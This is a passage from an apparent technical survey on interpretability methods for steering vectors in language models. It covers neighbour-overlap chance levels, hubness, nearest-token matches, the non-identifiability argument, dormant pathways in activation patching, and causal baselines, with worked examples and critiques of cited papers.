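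Finding steered states near those of natural polite replies does little to confirm that a vector encodes politeness. A vector that encoded length would also move states there if the polite replies were long. Including short polite replies and long rude ones in the natural pool lets one count the neighbours separately by length and by politeness. If most neighbours are long and only half are polite, "length" is the better label.

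When the states land outside the natural range, that argument is no longer available. The vector may still represent the feature, for at least three reasons that a researcher can test:

- The multiplier may be too large for a good direction. The test should then be repeated at the smallest multiplier that reliably changes the behaviour.
- The natural sample may be too narrow. If 20% of new natural states also fall outside a limit meant to include 95%, the limit is wrong.
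- The unusual part of the shift may be irrelevant to the behaviour. One can split the vector into a part along directions in which natural states vary widely and a remainder, and steer with each at its original length. If the first part alone produces the behaviour and keeps the states in range, the original vector contained a natural feature plus something the model did not need. If only the remainder works, the case for a natural feature is much weaker.

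## Overlap of neighbour lists and its chance level

Researchers can also use neighbour lists to compare two whole spaces, such as the hidden states for the same prompts at two layers or in two prompt formats. If a model represents a concept similarly in both, examples that are close together in one space should usually be close together in the other. Only the order of the distances matters, so the spaces can differ in scale and number of dimensions. One space can instead be based on human judgements of word similarity, since these also give each word a list of neighbours.

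### Definition and chance level

Let $N_k^X(i)$ be the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in space $X$, and $N_k^Y(i)$ the corresponding set in space $Y$. The neighbour overlap of that item is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common,

$$o_i = \frac{\lvert N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k},$$

and the overlap of the two spaces is the average of $o_i$ over all $n$ items.

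If the spaces are unrelated, the list in $Y$ is a random choice of $k$ from the $n-1$ other items. Each item on the list in $X$ then has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being on the list in $Y$, so the expected overlap is

$$\frac{k}{n-1}.$$

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove this for independent samples in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The result does not depend on the number of dimensions.

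Suppose a team records hidden states for 101 prompts in two formats and uses $k = 5$. The chance level is 5/100, or 0.05. One prompt has neighbours 3, 17, 22, 40 and 68 in the first format and 17, 22, 51, 68 and 90 in the second, so its overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. An average overlap of 0.32 over all prompts would be more than six times the chance level. Overlap for a single prompt is less convincing, because about 23% of prompts would have at least one neighbour in common between the two formats by chance.

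The chance level is much higher for small sets. For 20 steering vectors, like those that Abootorabi and colleagues built for Schwartz's values, it is 0.26 with $k = 5$.

An overlap above chance can also have a trivial cause. Neighbour lists from two formats of the same questions can overlap because the topics are the same, and lists from neighbouring layers can overlap because those layers share most of what is in the residual stream. Adding a constant vector to every state preserves Euclidean distances, so the overlap between steered and unsteered states is 1 for any steering vector at the layer where it is added. Using activation differences instead of raw hidden states removes much of the topic information, so the overlap depends more on the behaviour.

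### Word associations and hidden states

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a word's neighbours in a model's hidden states match the words that the model treats as similar in its answers. They used 5,000 common English nouns and eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Schiekiera and colleagues measured behaviour with two tasks. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue word with 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to it. Each cue had 313 such trials, enough to pair it once with every other noun. In the free-association task, the model gave five associated words, 126 times per cue. Two cues counted as similar if they drew similar responses. For the hidden states, they took each noun's vector from a fixed prompt or averaged it over 50 natural sentences, then centred the vectors.

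The table shows how much the neighbour lists from the hidden states overlap with those from several other sources, averaged over models. FastText provides static word vectors, BERT is an older language model, and the consensus averages the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models. The chance levels follow from the formula.

| Source of the other neighbour list | Overlap, $k = 5$ | Overlap, $k = 200$ |
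|---|---|---|
| Consensus of other models | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Forced choice | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| FastText | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Chance level | 0.001 | 0.04 |

Free association reached 0.18 at $k = 5$ and did worse with longer lists.

Part of the rise with $k$ is due to chance. Subtracting the chance level and dividing by one minus that level puts both columns on the same scale. Forced choice still rises, from 0.20 to 0.26, but BERT stays at 0.16.

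All these overlaps are far above chance, so chance is a weak baseline. FastText, which has no access to the models, still reaches 0.15 at $k = 5$, only 0.05 below forced choice. In a separate test on new words, adding both behavioural measures to FastText, BERT and the consensus raised the explained variance in hidden-state similarity from 0.569 to 0.587. The models' answers therefore contain some information specific to their own hidden states, but most of the predictable structure is common to many models.

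A low overlap can also mean that one of the lists is noisy. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the weaker result for free association to its open vocabulary, because two cues rarely draw the same words. Splitting the trials in half and computing the overlap between the halves would show how high the score could reasonably go. The same check would be useful if human associations replaced the models' answers.

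### Hubs

Hubs, which are points that appear on unusually many neighbour lists, also distort those lists. Suppose we draw 10,000 points in 300 dimensions, with each coordinate normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A typical point lies about 17.3 from the centre, and two typical points are about 24.5 apart, with a spread of only about 1. Because all the points are nearly the same distance apart, small differences in distance determine which are nearest.

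Points slightly closer to the centre appear on more neighbour lists because they are a little closer to everything. With $k = 10$, a point at the typical distance of 17.3 from the centre appears on about two lists, while a point at a distance of 15.8 appears on roughly 100. About 160 of the 10,000 points lie within 15.8 of the centre, and these become hubs without having anything in common with the points whose lists they appear on.

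To detect hubs, a researcher counts the number of lists $N_k(x)$ on which each point $x$ appears. These counts always average $k$. If $s$ is their standard deviation, their skewness is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\left(\frac{N_k(x)-k}{s}\right)^3.$$

Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts. For example, if 98 of 100 points each appear on 9 lists and the other two each appear on 59, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 7 and the skewness is 6.9.

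Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019), in *scikit-hubness*, provide software that computes this skewness and implements several corrections. One of these, local scaling, judges each distance relative to the distances that are normal for the two points involved. If $\sigma_x$ is the distance from $x$ to its own $k$th neighbour, it ranks pairs by

$$\frac{d(x,y)^2}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}.$$

Suppose a point $q$ with $\sigma_q = 10$ is 10 away from a hub with $\sigma = 8$ and 11 away from an ordinary point with $\sigma = 11$. The scaled values are 100/80 = 1.25 for the hub and 121/110 = 1.10 for the ordinary point, so the ordinary point becomes the nearer neighbour. Mutual proximity, another correction, counts two points as close only if the distance between them is small compared with each point's distances to other points. After either correction, the researcher should recompute the skewness to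 check that it has fallen.

### Hubs in language models

Not every hub is an error. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) looked for hubs in five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 50,000 short text passages from each of three collections. It set $k$ to 10 and counted any point on at least 100 neighbour lists as a hub. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on one collection.

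| Comparison | Hubs | Skewness | Lists containing the largest hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with possible next tokens, by predicted probability | 501 | 87 | 15,174 |
| Passages with passages, by Euclidean distance | 85 | 4 | 279 |
| Tokens with tokens, by Euclidean distance | 154 | 120 | 75,630 |

The model makes the first comparison when it predicts the next token. The hubs in this comparison are common tokens such as commas, line breaks and "the", which are reasonable candidates after many different passages. When Pythia's most probable token was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time on this collection, compared with 28% for other tokens. Hub predictions were also more accurate in every other combination of model and collection. Removing these hubs would remove information about what the model predicts.

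Researchers make the other two comparisons, and the hubs in those were mostly noise. Hub passages appeared as neighbours of passages on unrelated subjects, and hub tokens were largely "junk", such as odd runs of spaces and rare code fragments. Nielsen and colleagues recommend correcting for hubs in these cases. The same problem can arise when researchers compare hidden states with one another, so they should inspect the largest hubs before interpreting an overlap.

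### Neighbour overlap in the debate over converging representations

Much of what we know about neighbour overlap comes from a debate about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, models' representations converge as the models improve, even if one model learns from text and another from images. They supported it with neighbour overlaps for 1,024 images and their captions, using $k = 10$ nearest neighbours.

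Gröger and colleagues pointed out two ways such scores can rise without any real similarity. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare all the pairwise similarities in one space with all those in the other. Their chance level grows with the ratio of dimensions to items, so larger models look more alike. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs, and the best of many chance results is higher than a typical one.

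They corrected both problems by comparing each score with scores from randomly re-paired items. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but found little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

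Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. They kept the 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries but searched for neighbours in larger sets. With $k = 10$, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million pairs. The chance level fell by a larger factor, so the ratio of overlap to chance rose from 14 to about 12,000. Reporting only the overlap or only this ratio could therefore be misleading.

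Two language models, or two image models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets, so high overlap is possible in a large set. The overlap between images and text was also stable when $k$ was kept at 1% of the set's size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1%, and sharing a broad category is often enough to be among them. When the set has 15 million items, models must agree on much finer distinctions to share any of their ten nearest neighbours.

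In steering data with 1,000 prompts and $k = 10$, a high overlap between the neighbour lists from two prompt formats may only show that both formats group the prompts by topic. A researcher can test for finer agreement by adding many prompts on the same topics while keeping $k$ at 10. If the overlap stayed high, that would be good evidence that the two formats also arrange prompts within a topic in similar ways.

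You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separate the identity of the neighbours from their distances. They rescale the distances in each space, then give a shared neighbour the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log d_X - \log d_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its distances in the two spaces. A small $\tau$ makes the test strict. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for $\tau = 1$, 0.39 for $\tau = 0.1$ and almost zero for $\tau = 0.01$.

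On average, the calibrated overlap retained 86% of its unweighted value at $\tau = 1$, 39% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.01. Some decline is inevitable, and these figures are roughly what one would expect if distances to shared neighbours typically differed by 10–15%. More informatively, overlap also rose less steeply with model capability as the test became stricter. Two spaces can therefore have the same neighbours even if the distances to them don't match closely.

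You and colleagues also argue that the agreement is not only local. They built a minimum spanning tree in each space, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the items, and measured how many links the two trees shared. This score had a rank correlation of 0.97 with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs of models. However, the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. The score is therefore partly local by construction, which makes the high correlation weaker evidence of global agreement.

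### Permutation calibration for hidden states

Gröger and colleagues' method applies directly to hidden states from two prompt formats, two models, or a model and a set of human judgements:

1. Choose the items, the distance measure and $k$ in advance. Find every item's neighbours in both spaces, at every layer under consideration.
2. Compute the statistic to be reported. If this is the best overlap over all pairs of layers, call that maximum $T$.
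3. Randomly re-pair the items of the second space with those of the first, using the same re-pairing at every layer.
4. Recompute the whole statistic, including the search for the best pair of layers. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 200 times.
5. Sort the random values together with $T$, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold $t$. With 200 re-pairings, this is the 191st of 201 values.
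6. Report the calibrated score, $(T-t)/(1-t)$, or zero if $T$ is below $t$. Compute the p-value from the random values as in the Mantel test.

If the best overlap is 0.32 and the threshold is 0.07, the calibrated score is 0.25/0.93, or 0.27. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then selecting the best result would still inflate the score.

Random re-pairing assumes the items are interchangeable, which is untrue if they come in groups. Suppose 1,000 questions come from 20 templates with 50 questions each, and every question's ten nearest neighbours share its template in both spaces. Even if the spaces are otherwise unrelated, the expected overlap will be 10/49, or 0.20, while the ordinary chance level is 0.01. Re-pairing questions only within their own template gives the correct baseline of 0.20 for a claim that the spaces share structure beyond the templates.

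The calibration also doesn't remove the effect of hubs that the two spaces share. Suppose that among 1,001 items with $k = 10$, the same ten hubs each appear on half the lists in each space, independently across the two spaces. An item's two lists then share 2.5 hubs on average, for an overlap of about 0.25. Re-pairing also scrambles which items are hubs, so the baseline stays at 0.01 and the overlap looks highly significant.

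One can measure this effect by comparing each item's list in the first space with a different item's list in the second, without renaming the items on either list. In the example, this also gives an overlap of about 0.25. The same items are hubs in both spaces, but the lists show no further similarity in which items belong together.

### Nearest vocabulary tokens

Researchers also look up a steering vector's nearest neighbours among the model's tokens, hoping these will reveal what the vector means. They compute the vector's cosine similarity with every row of the embedding matrix, which holds the vectors for input tokens, or of the unembedding matrix, which holds the vectors that determine output scores. A refusal vector might be closest to "sorry" and "cannot".

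The best match looks impressive partly because it is the best of so many. For a random vector in $d$ dimensions, each cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. Among $V$ tokens, the number whose cosine exceeds $z$ standard deviations is roughly $V e^{-z^2/2}$. Setting this to 1 and solving for $z$ gives a best match of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln V}{d}}.$$

For $V$ = 128,000 and $d$ = 4,096, the approximation gives 0.08, slightly above the true average, which is closer to 0.07. About 170 tokens would exceed 0.047, the three-standard-deviation limit for a single pair, so a researcher who used that limit could find a plausible word for almost any vector.

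The chance level is higher if the vectors vary mainly along fewer directions. An effective dimension of 1,000 would raise it to about 0.15. A better baseline is the best match for steering vectors built for unrelated behaviours at the same layer. Those vectors' neighbour lists also help to identify junk tokens that are close to every vector and so don't help to interpret any one of them.

A match well above chance may still account for little of the steering vector, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the vector accounts for only 9% of its squared length.

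Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used each vector's best match among the token embeddings to help choose layers for steering. They studied versions of Llama and Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering. They computed a vector for each behaviour, such as backtracking (abandoning one approach for another), by taking the mean hidden state in passages that showed the behaviour and subtracting the mean over all the data. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, vectors from the first layers were highly similar to individual token embeddings, while in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the similarities were more uniform across layers.

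Venhoff and colleagues concluded that the early Llama vectors captured tokens rather than behaviour, and avoided those layers. They steered at layer 12 in Llama and at layers 24 and 29 in Qwen. They did not compare the best matches with a chance level, which by the formula is about 0.08 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen. The missing comparison matters little for the high values in Llama's first layers, but it makes lower values hard to interpret.

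Early vectors resemble tokens for a simple reason. Before the first layer, a hidden state is just the token's embedding. If token $t$ makes up a fraction $f_+(t)$ of the passages with the behaviour and $f_-(t)$ of the comparison data, the difference in means is exactly

$$\sum_t \bigl(f_+(t) - f_-(t)\bigr)\,e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. If backtracking passages often begin with "Wait", the vector will contain a large multiple of the embedding of "Wait". This shows which word was more common in the data, and would be true even if the model had no concept of backtracking. For a CAA vector with balanced answer letters, the sum is zero, because both letters are equally common on each side.

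A word can also accompany a concept in later layers. If a backtracking vector from a middle layer is close to the output vector for "Wait", the vector might represent the decision to change approach or only make the model more likely to write "Wait". Steering could succeed in both cases, because writing "Wait" may well lead the model to change approach.

To separate the two, a researcher can rebuild the vector from passages that change approach without using "Wait", and include passages that use "Wait" for other reasons in the comparison data. If the new vector still causes backtracking when the model is prevented from writing "Wait", the word alone cannot explain the effect. The researcher can also remove the steering vector's component along the "Wait" token's vector and steer with the remainder.

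A vector with no meaningful token neighbours may still represent a coherent feature. Many concepts have no single-token name, and a vector from a middle layer may affect the output only after later layers have transformed it.

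## Different directions with the same effect on behaviour

Comparing steering vectors by cosine assumes that a behaviour has one direction. Some results already described fit that assumption badly. Vectors built from different prompt types steered Llama 2 about equally well with cosines between them as low as 0.07, and in the chain-of-thought experiments vectors transferred between settings without aligning. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that such cases are unavoidable because a model's outputs can never single out one steering vector. If this is right, a low cosine between two vectors that steer alike doesn't count against either of them, and successful steering is no evidence that a vector is the model's own direction for the behaviour.

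### The identifiability argument

Let $o(h)$ be the logits, the model's raw scores for every token in the vocabulary, when the hidden state at some layer is $h$. The argument has four steps:

1. For small changes, the logits respond approximately linearly, so $o(h + \lambda v) \approx o(h) + \lambda Jv$. The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, lists how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of the hidden state.
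2. Some directions are inert, meaning that moving the hidden state along them leaves every logit unchanged. If $u$ is inert, $Ju = 0$.
3. Then $J(v + \beta u) = Jv$ for any number $\beta$, so $v$ and $v + \beta u$ steer identically.
4. Since $\beta$ can be anything, infinitely many vectors steer exactly like $v$, and no amount of output data can tell them apart.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) illustrates this with a toy network. For an input $x$, its three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The first unit isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but dormant (always zero), so only the third contributes to the output. For inputs that are 1 apart, CAA would compute a mean difference of $(1, 0, 1)$.

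| Vector added | Cosine with the mean difference | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1.00 | $x + 1$ |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | 0.71 | $x + 1$ |
| $(½, ½, 0)$ | 0.50 | $x + 1$ |
| $(0, ½, 0)$ | 0.00 | $x + 1$ |
| $(-1, 0, 1)$ | 0.00 | $x + 1$ |

All five vectors have the same effect for every input and at every strength, although two of them are at right angles to the mean difference. The algebra is therefore sound, and the remaining question is whether a language model satisfies the premises as closely as this network does.

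### Testing the premises

The linear approximation holds only for small changes. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they give identical outputs at every strength, but they prove equivalence only for the linear approximation and leave the exact case to future work. Steering strong enough to change an answer may well change $J$ too, and a direction that had no effect at $h$ can have one at $h + \lambda v$. A researcher can test whether the approximation holds by doubling $\lambda$ and checking whether the logit changes double.

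Exactly inert directions also probably don't exist. In Llama 3.1 8B, $J$ has about 128,000 rows, one per token, and 4,096 columns. An inert direction would have to satisfy 128,000 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which is usually impossible unless the equations are redundant. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the effective rank of $J$, which counts only the directions whose effect exceeds some small fraction of the largest, such as one ten-thousandth. The remaining directions still have a weak effect. Adding a moderate amount of one would hardly matter, but $\beta$ can no longer be arbitrarily large.

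Llama's last layer has a nearly inert direction, that of the hidden state itself. Llama rescales this state to a standard size before computing the logits, so making it longer changes almost nothing. The direction is different for every prompt.

That is a problem for the argument because a steering vector is meant to work on many prompts, and $J$ depends on the prompt. Two vectors are equivalent only if their difference is inert for all of those prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that Llama has 57 active dimensions out of 4,096 and that Qwen2.5-3B has 139 out of 2,048. If different prompts had unrelated active dimensions, 72 prompts would be enough to leave no shared inert direction in Llama, and 15 in Qwen. If every prompt had the same active dimensions, adding prompts would not shrink the inert space. Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise the issue but assume that prompts share their active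 dimensions, without measuring how much they do.

The answer probably lies in between, since all prompts pass through the same weights. One could measure this by averaging $J^{\top}J$ over many prompts. An eigenvector of that average with an eigenvalue near zero is a direction that has little effect on the output for any of those prompts. CAA makes the requirement stricter because it adds its vector at every token after the prompt. Later tokens attend to those steered states, so an inert direction must also leave their logits unchanged.

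Venkatesh and Kurapath also give an argument that allows the weights to change. Suppose an invertible matrix $A$ stretches the hidden states, as described earlier, and the next layer's weights are changed to undo the stretch. Adding $Av$ to the changed model then gives the same outputs as adding $v$ to the original. But this doesn't give a fixed model any alternative steering vectors, because adding $Av$ to the original model would generally have a different effect from adding $v$.

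### Experiments with added random vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed $v$ as the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts. They then added to $v$ a random unit vector at right angles to it and compared the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts, using pre-trained classifiers to score the generated text for the trait.

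They report Cohen's $d$, the difference between two mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treat an absolute value below 0.2 as equivalence. A separate experiment compared $v$ with the first principal component of the hidden states for the same prompts. The table gives the range over the five traits.

| Measure | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| $\lvert d\rvert$ after adding a random vector, mean of 10 | 0.06–0.19 | 0.09–0.16 |
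| $\lvert d\rvert$ after adding a random vector, mean of 50 | 0.08–0.27 | 0.10–0.29 |
| $\lvert d\rvert$ between $v$ and the principal component | 0.07–0.23 | 0.01–0.25 |
| Cosine between $v$ and the principal component | −0.54 to 0.32 | −0.32 to 0.27 |

Three of the ten averages over 50 random vectors exceed the threshold of 0.2, as do two of the ten comparisons with the principal component, but most of the differences are tiny. If two groups of 100 scores came from the same distribution, sampling noise alone would produce an average $\lvert d\rvert$ of about 0.11. In the ten-vector test, the averages over traits were 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. The random vectors had almost no detectable effect on the trait scores. The directions may be inert, but there are several other possible reasons.

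The added vector may have been short relative to $v$. It had length 1, while $v$ was a raw mean difference whose length Venkatesh and Kurapath do not give. If $v$ had length 10, the sum would have a cosine of 0.995 with $v$, so similar steering would be unsurprising. The test would be much more demanding if $v$ had length 1, because the cosine would then be 0.71. They write that scores stay nearly unchanged even when the perturbation is about as long as the steering vector, but without the lengths we can't tell which vectors this applies to.

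Even a long random vector would probably have little effect on any one trait. Let $g$ be the gradient of the formality score, the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the score fastest. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's cosine with $g$ has a standard deviation of 1/64. If $v$ has a cosine of 0.3 with $g$, a random vector of the same length typically changes formality about 5% as much as $v$ does. The random vector might still change the topic or the grammar considerably, but the formality classifier would not detect that.

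Another possibility is that $v$ itself did very little. An earlier version of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* claims that orthogonal perturbations kept 95–100% of the original steering efficacy. But for formality, politeness and humour, a random vector added without $v$ reached 96–102% of the efficacy of $v$. This contradicts the argument, because an inert vector added by itself should have an efficacy of zero. The simplest explanation is that the percentages compare trait scores rather than changes in those scores. If unsteered text scores 0.88 for formality and steering raises this to 0.90, a random vector that does nothing will appear 98% as effective as $v$.

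That version also sets a stricter criterion, under which the scores of equivalent vectors should correlate strongly from prompt to prompt. The correlations were between −0.03 and 0.41, which doesn't meet the criterion, although random variation in the generated text could explain some of the shortfall.

The latest version drops the percentage claim from its abstract, covers more traits, and replaces word-based scores with pre-trained classifiers. These changes improve the paper, but they do not show how long the steering vectors were or whether the inert directions are shared across prompts.

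### Logits, ranks and signs

The latest version also compares logits, which register changes that a formality classifier would miss. Venkatesh and Kurapath measure how far adding an orthogonal vector to $v$ moves the logits, then divide that by the distance between the logits for $v$ and those for a random vector. They treat a low ratio as a sign of equivalence.

Suppose that $v$ moves the logits by a distance $A$ and that the added vector moves them by $B$ in an unrelated direction. A random vector of the same length as the added one should also move them by about $B$, so the ratio is

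$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{A^2 + B^2}}.$$

This is below 1 for any $A$ and $B$, even if the model has no inert directions. If $A$ and $B$ are equal, it is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, because two vectors of equal length at right angles are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. In all ten combinations of model and trait, the reported distance to the random vector was within 15% of $\sqrt{A^2 + B^2}$. For Qwen, the added vector therefore moved the logits about as much as the steering vector did, which is good evidence that the added vector was not inert.

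Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of inert directions from the covariance matrix of hidden states for 200 prompts, by counting the directions with noticeable variance. With 200 prompts, that matrix has a rank of at most 199, so at least 95% of Llama's directions and 90% of Qwen's would look inert even if the hidden states filled the whole space. The reported shares, 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, also equal 1 − rank/1,000, whereas dividing by each model's actual number of dimensions gives 98.6% and 93.2%.

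A larger sample would not fix this, because the covariance matrix describes the directions in which natural hidden states vary, while $J$ describes which changes affect the output. In the toy network, classifying directions by variance would misclassify both the unit that never varies, which has the largest weight on the output, and a unit that varies with every input but has no weight on the output.

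The comparison with the principal component is hard to interpret because a principal component has no natural sign. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and $\lvert d\rvert$ was 0.19, which Venkatesh and Kurapath present as two nearly opposite vectors with equivalent effects. A cosine of −0.54 is an angle of 123°, which is 57° short of opposite. More importantly, unless a researcher fixes the component's sign by some rule, the cosine could equally have been 0.54. Reversing a vector roughly reverses its effect, so at most one of the two signs can match a vector that really steers. It would help to test both signs, because if both produced the same sentiment scores as $v$, probably none of the three vectors did much.

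### What remains of the argument

A weaker version of the argument holds even without inert directions. Suppose a researcher judges steering vectors by a single score with gradient $g$. To a first approximation, adding $\lambda v$ changes the score by $\lambda\,g\cdot v$. This change stays the same if we add to $v$ any vector orthogonal to $g$, and in a space of $d$ dimensions those vectors form a $(d-1)$-dimensional subspace. The same is true of a score averaged over many prompts, with $g$ replaced by the average gradient. So no single measure of behaviour, such as a politeness score, can pick out one direction.

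There is a limit, however, to how many unrelated vectors can work well. If $n$ unit vectors are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of $a$ with $g$, the squares of those cosines cannot add up to more than 1. Therefore

$$n \le \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

With a cosine of 0.3, there can be at most 11 such vectors, and with 0.1 at most 100. A vector with a lower cosine must also be longer to have the same effect. This fits a result from Sinii and colleagues, who trained additional vectors orthogonal to the original at the same layer and found that none steered as well. Two orthogonal vectors with similar effects are therefore unsurprising, but hundreds that are equally effective at the same small length would suggest that the linear approximation had failed.

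The mean difference does not have this ambiguity, because the hidden states determine exactly one vector once a researcher has fixed the examples, the layer and the token position. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the researcher can see the hidden states, but their formal test for equivalence compares only outputs. In the toy network, $(-1, 0, 1)$ steers exactly like the mean difference $(1, 0, 1)$, but no natural hidden state varies along it, which anyone who looked at the hidden states would notice.

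Different directions can have the same effect on behaviour, which is the best reason to run geometric checks. The checks measure how hidden states differ between two kinds of text, which can't be determined from outputs alone. But they don't show which part of that difference later layers use. In the toy network, every activation difference is a multiple of $(1, 0, 1)$, so the differences agree perfectly in direction, even though half the vector's squared length comes from a unit with no connection to the output.

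### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues used their toy network to criticise activation patching, a method related to steering in which a researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies part of the hidden state from one run into the other. If the output changes accordingly, that part appears to carry the information that distinguishes the inputs.

The inputs 1 and 5 give the hidden states $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Copying only the component along $(1, 1, 0)$ from the second run into the first changes the first run's hidden state to $(3, 2, 1)$ and its output to 5, as if the direction carried the input. But the unit that normally carries the input to the output still holds 1. The patch worked because the disconnected unit differed between the two runs, and this difference pushed the dormant unit to a value it never has in normal operation. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability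 illusion.

They propose two checks. The first removes the causally disconnected part of the direction and patches again. In the example, this leaves only the dormant unit, so patching copies a zero over a zero and has no effect. The second compares how much natural examples vary along the connected and disconnected parts, because examples hardly vary along a dormant direction.

Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recount in *Whose Effect Is It?*. A disconnected part is not enough to discredit a direction. The mean difference $(1, 0, 1)$ also has one, but the remaining unit still transmits the whole effect after a researcher removes it. Most directions computed from real hidden states probably contain something that later layers ignore, so the important result is the one from patching the connected part alone.

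Steering can use a dormant pathway even more directly than patching, because a steering vector such as $(0, ½, 0)$ adds to the dormant unit without needing the disconnected unit to set the size of the change. This changes the output on every input, through a pathway that unsteered inputs never use. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite related work by Grant and colleagues (2026), who showed that interventions can push hidden states outside their usual distribution and activate hidden pathways.

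### Parts with a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz combine geometric comparisons with a causal baseline. They study distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it from one input to another makes the model's output follow the first input. Patching along such a direction often changes the output more than copying the entire hidden state. It would be odd for part of the hidden state to contribute more than all of it, so the larger effect may not mean that the direction isolates a concept more cleanly.

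Their explanation is simple. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two hidden states and $g$ the gradient of the output. To a first approximation, patching along a unit vector $q$ changes the output by

$$(g\cdot q)(q\cdot\Delta).$$

Summing this over a complete set of perpendicular directions gives $g\cdot\Delta$, the effect of copying the whole state. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the other directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign. In the toy network, with inputs 1 apart, the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ contributes 1, $(1, -1, 0)$ contributes −1 and the third unit contributes 1. The dormant unit's contributions cancel when the whole state is copied, but patching along $(1, 1, 0)$ alone keeps only the positive one.

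For a single pair of inputs, the direction with the largest effect lies halfway between $g$ and $\Delta$. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, its effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

This is 1.5 for a cosine of 0.5 and 3 for a cosine of 0.2. A training method can inflate the effect more when the natural difference is less aligned with what the output responds to.

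Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on movie reviews with Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the final hidden state just before the model computes its output. The direction that DAS learned changed the answer 3.0 times as much as copying the whole state did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the ratio fell to nearly 1 across fourteen models. Most of the excess therefore came from the training objective, and a larger effect was not better evidence about the model.

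This problem applies directly to steering vectors trained to change outputs, like the ones that did not reproduce the circle of values. CAA vectors are less affected, because researchers compute them from hidden states without measuring the effect of steering. But choosing the layer or multiplier with the strongest effect reintroduces some selection for that effect.

A similar baseline would be useful for steering. Using prompts with and without the target behaviour, the researcher can copy the whole hidden state from one run into the other at the steering layer and token position, then record the change in the logit difference. If the response is linear, adding $v$ there with a multiplier of 1 should have about the same average effect. If producing the desired behaviour takes several times that effect, the experiment no longer shows how the model responds to the natural difference.

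### Causal tests of a steering vector

Four interventions provide evidence that cosines and neighbour counts cannot. The most common compares the steering vector with random vectors of the same norm, to test whether any disturbance of that size would have produced the behaviour. This test is easy to pass because even a small alignment with the relevant direction produces a much larger effect than a typical random vector. In 4,096 dimensions, a steering vector with a cosine of only 0.1 with the gradient of the behaviour score has an effect 6.4 times the standard deviation for random vectors, even though 99% of its squared length is unrelated to the score. Beating random vectors therefore shows that the direction matters, but is only weak evidence that it is the right one. Steering vectors for unrelated behaviours make a harder comparison, as they do in the neighbour tests.

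Removing the direction tests whether the model uses it without steering. If $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1 and $\mu$ is the mean hidden state, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$h - \bigl((h-\mu)\cdot\hat v\bigr)\,\hat v$$

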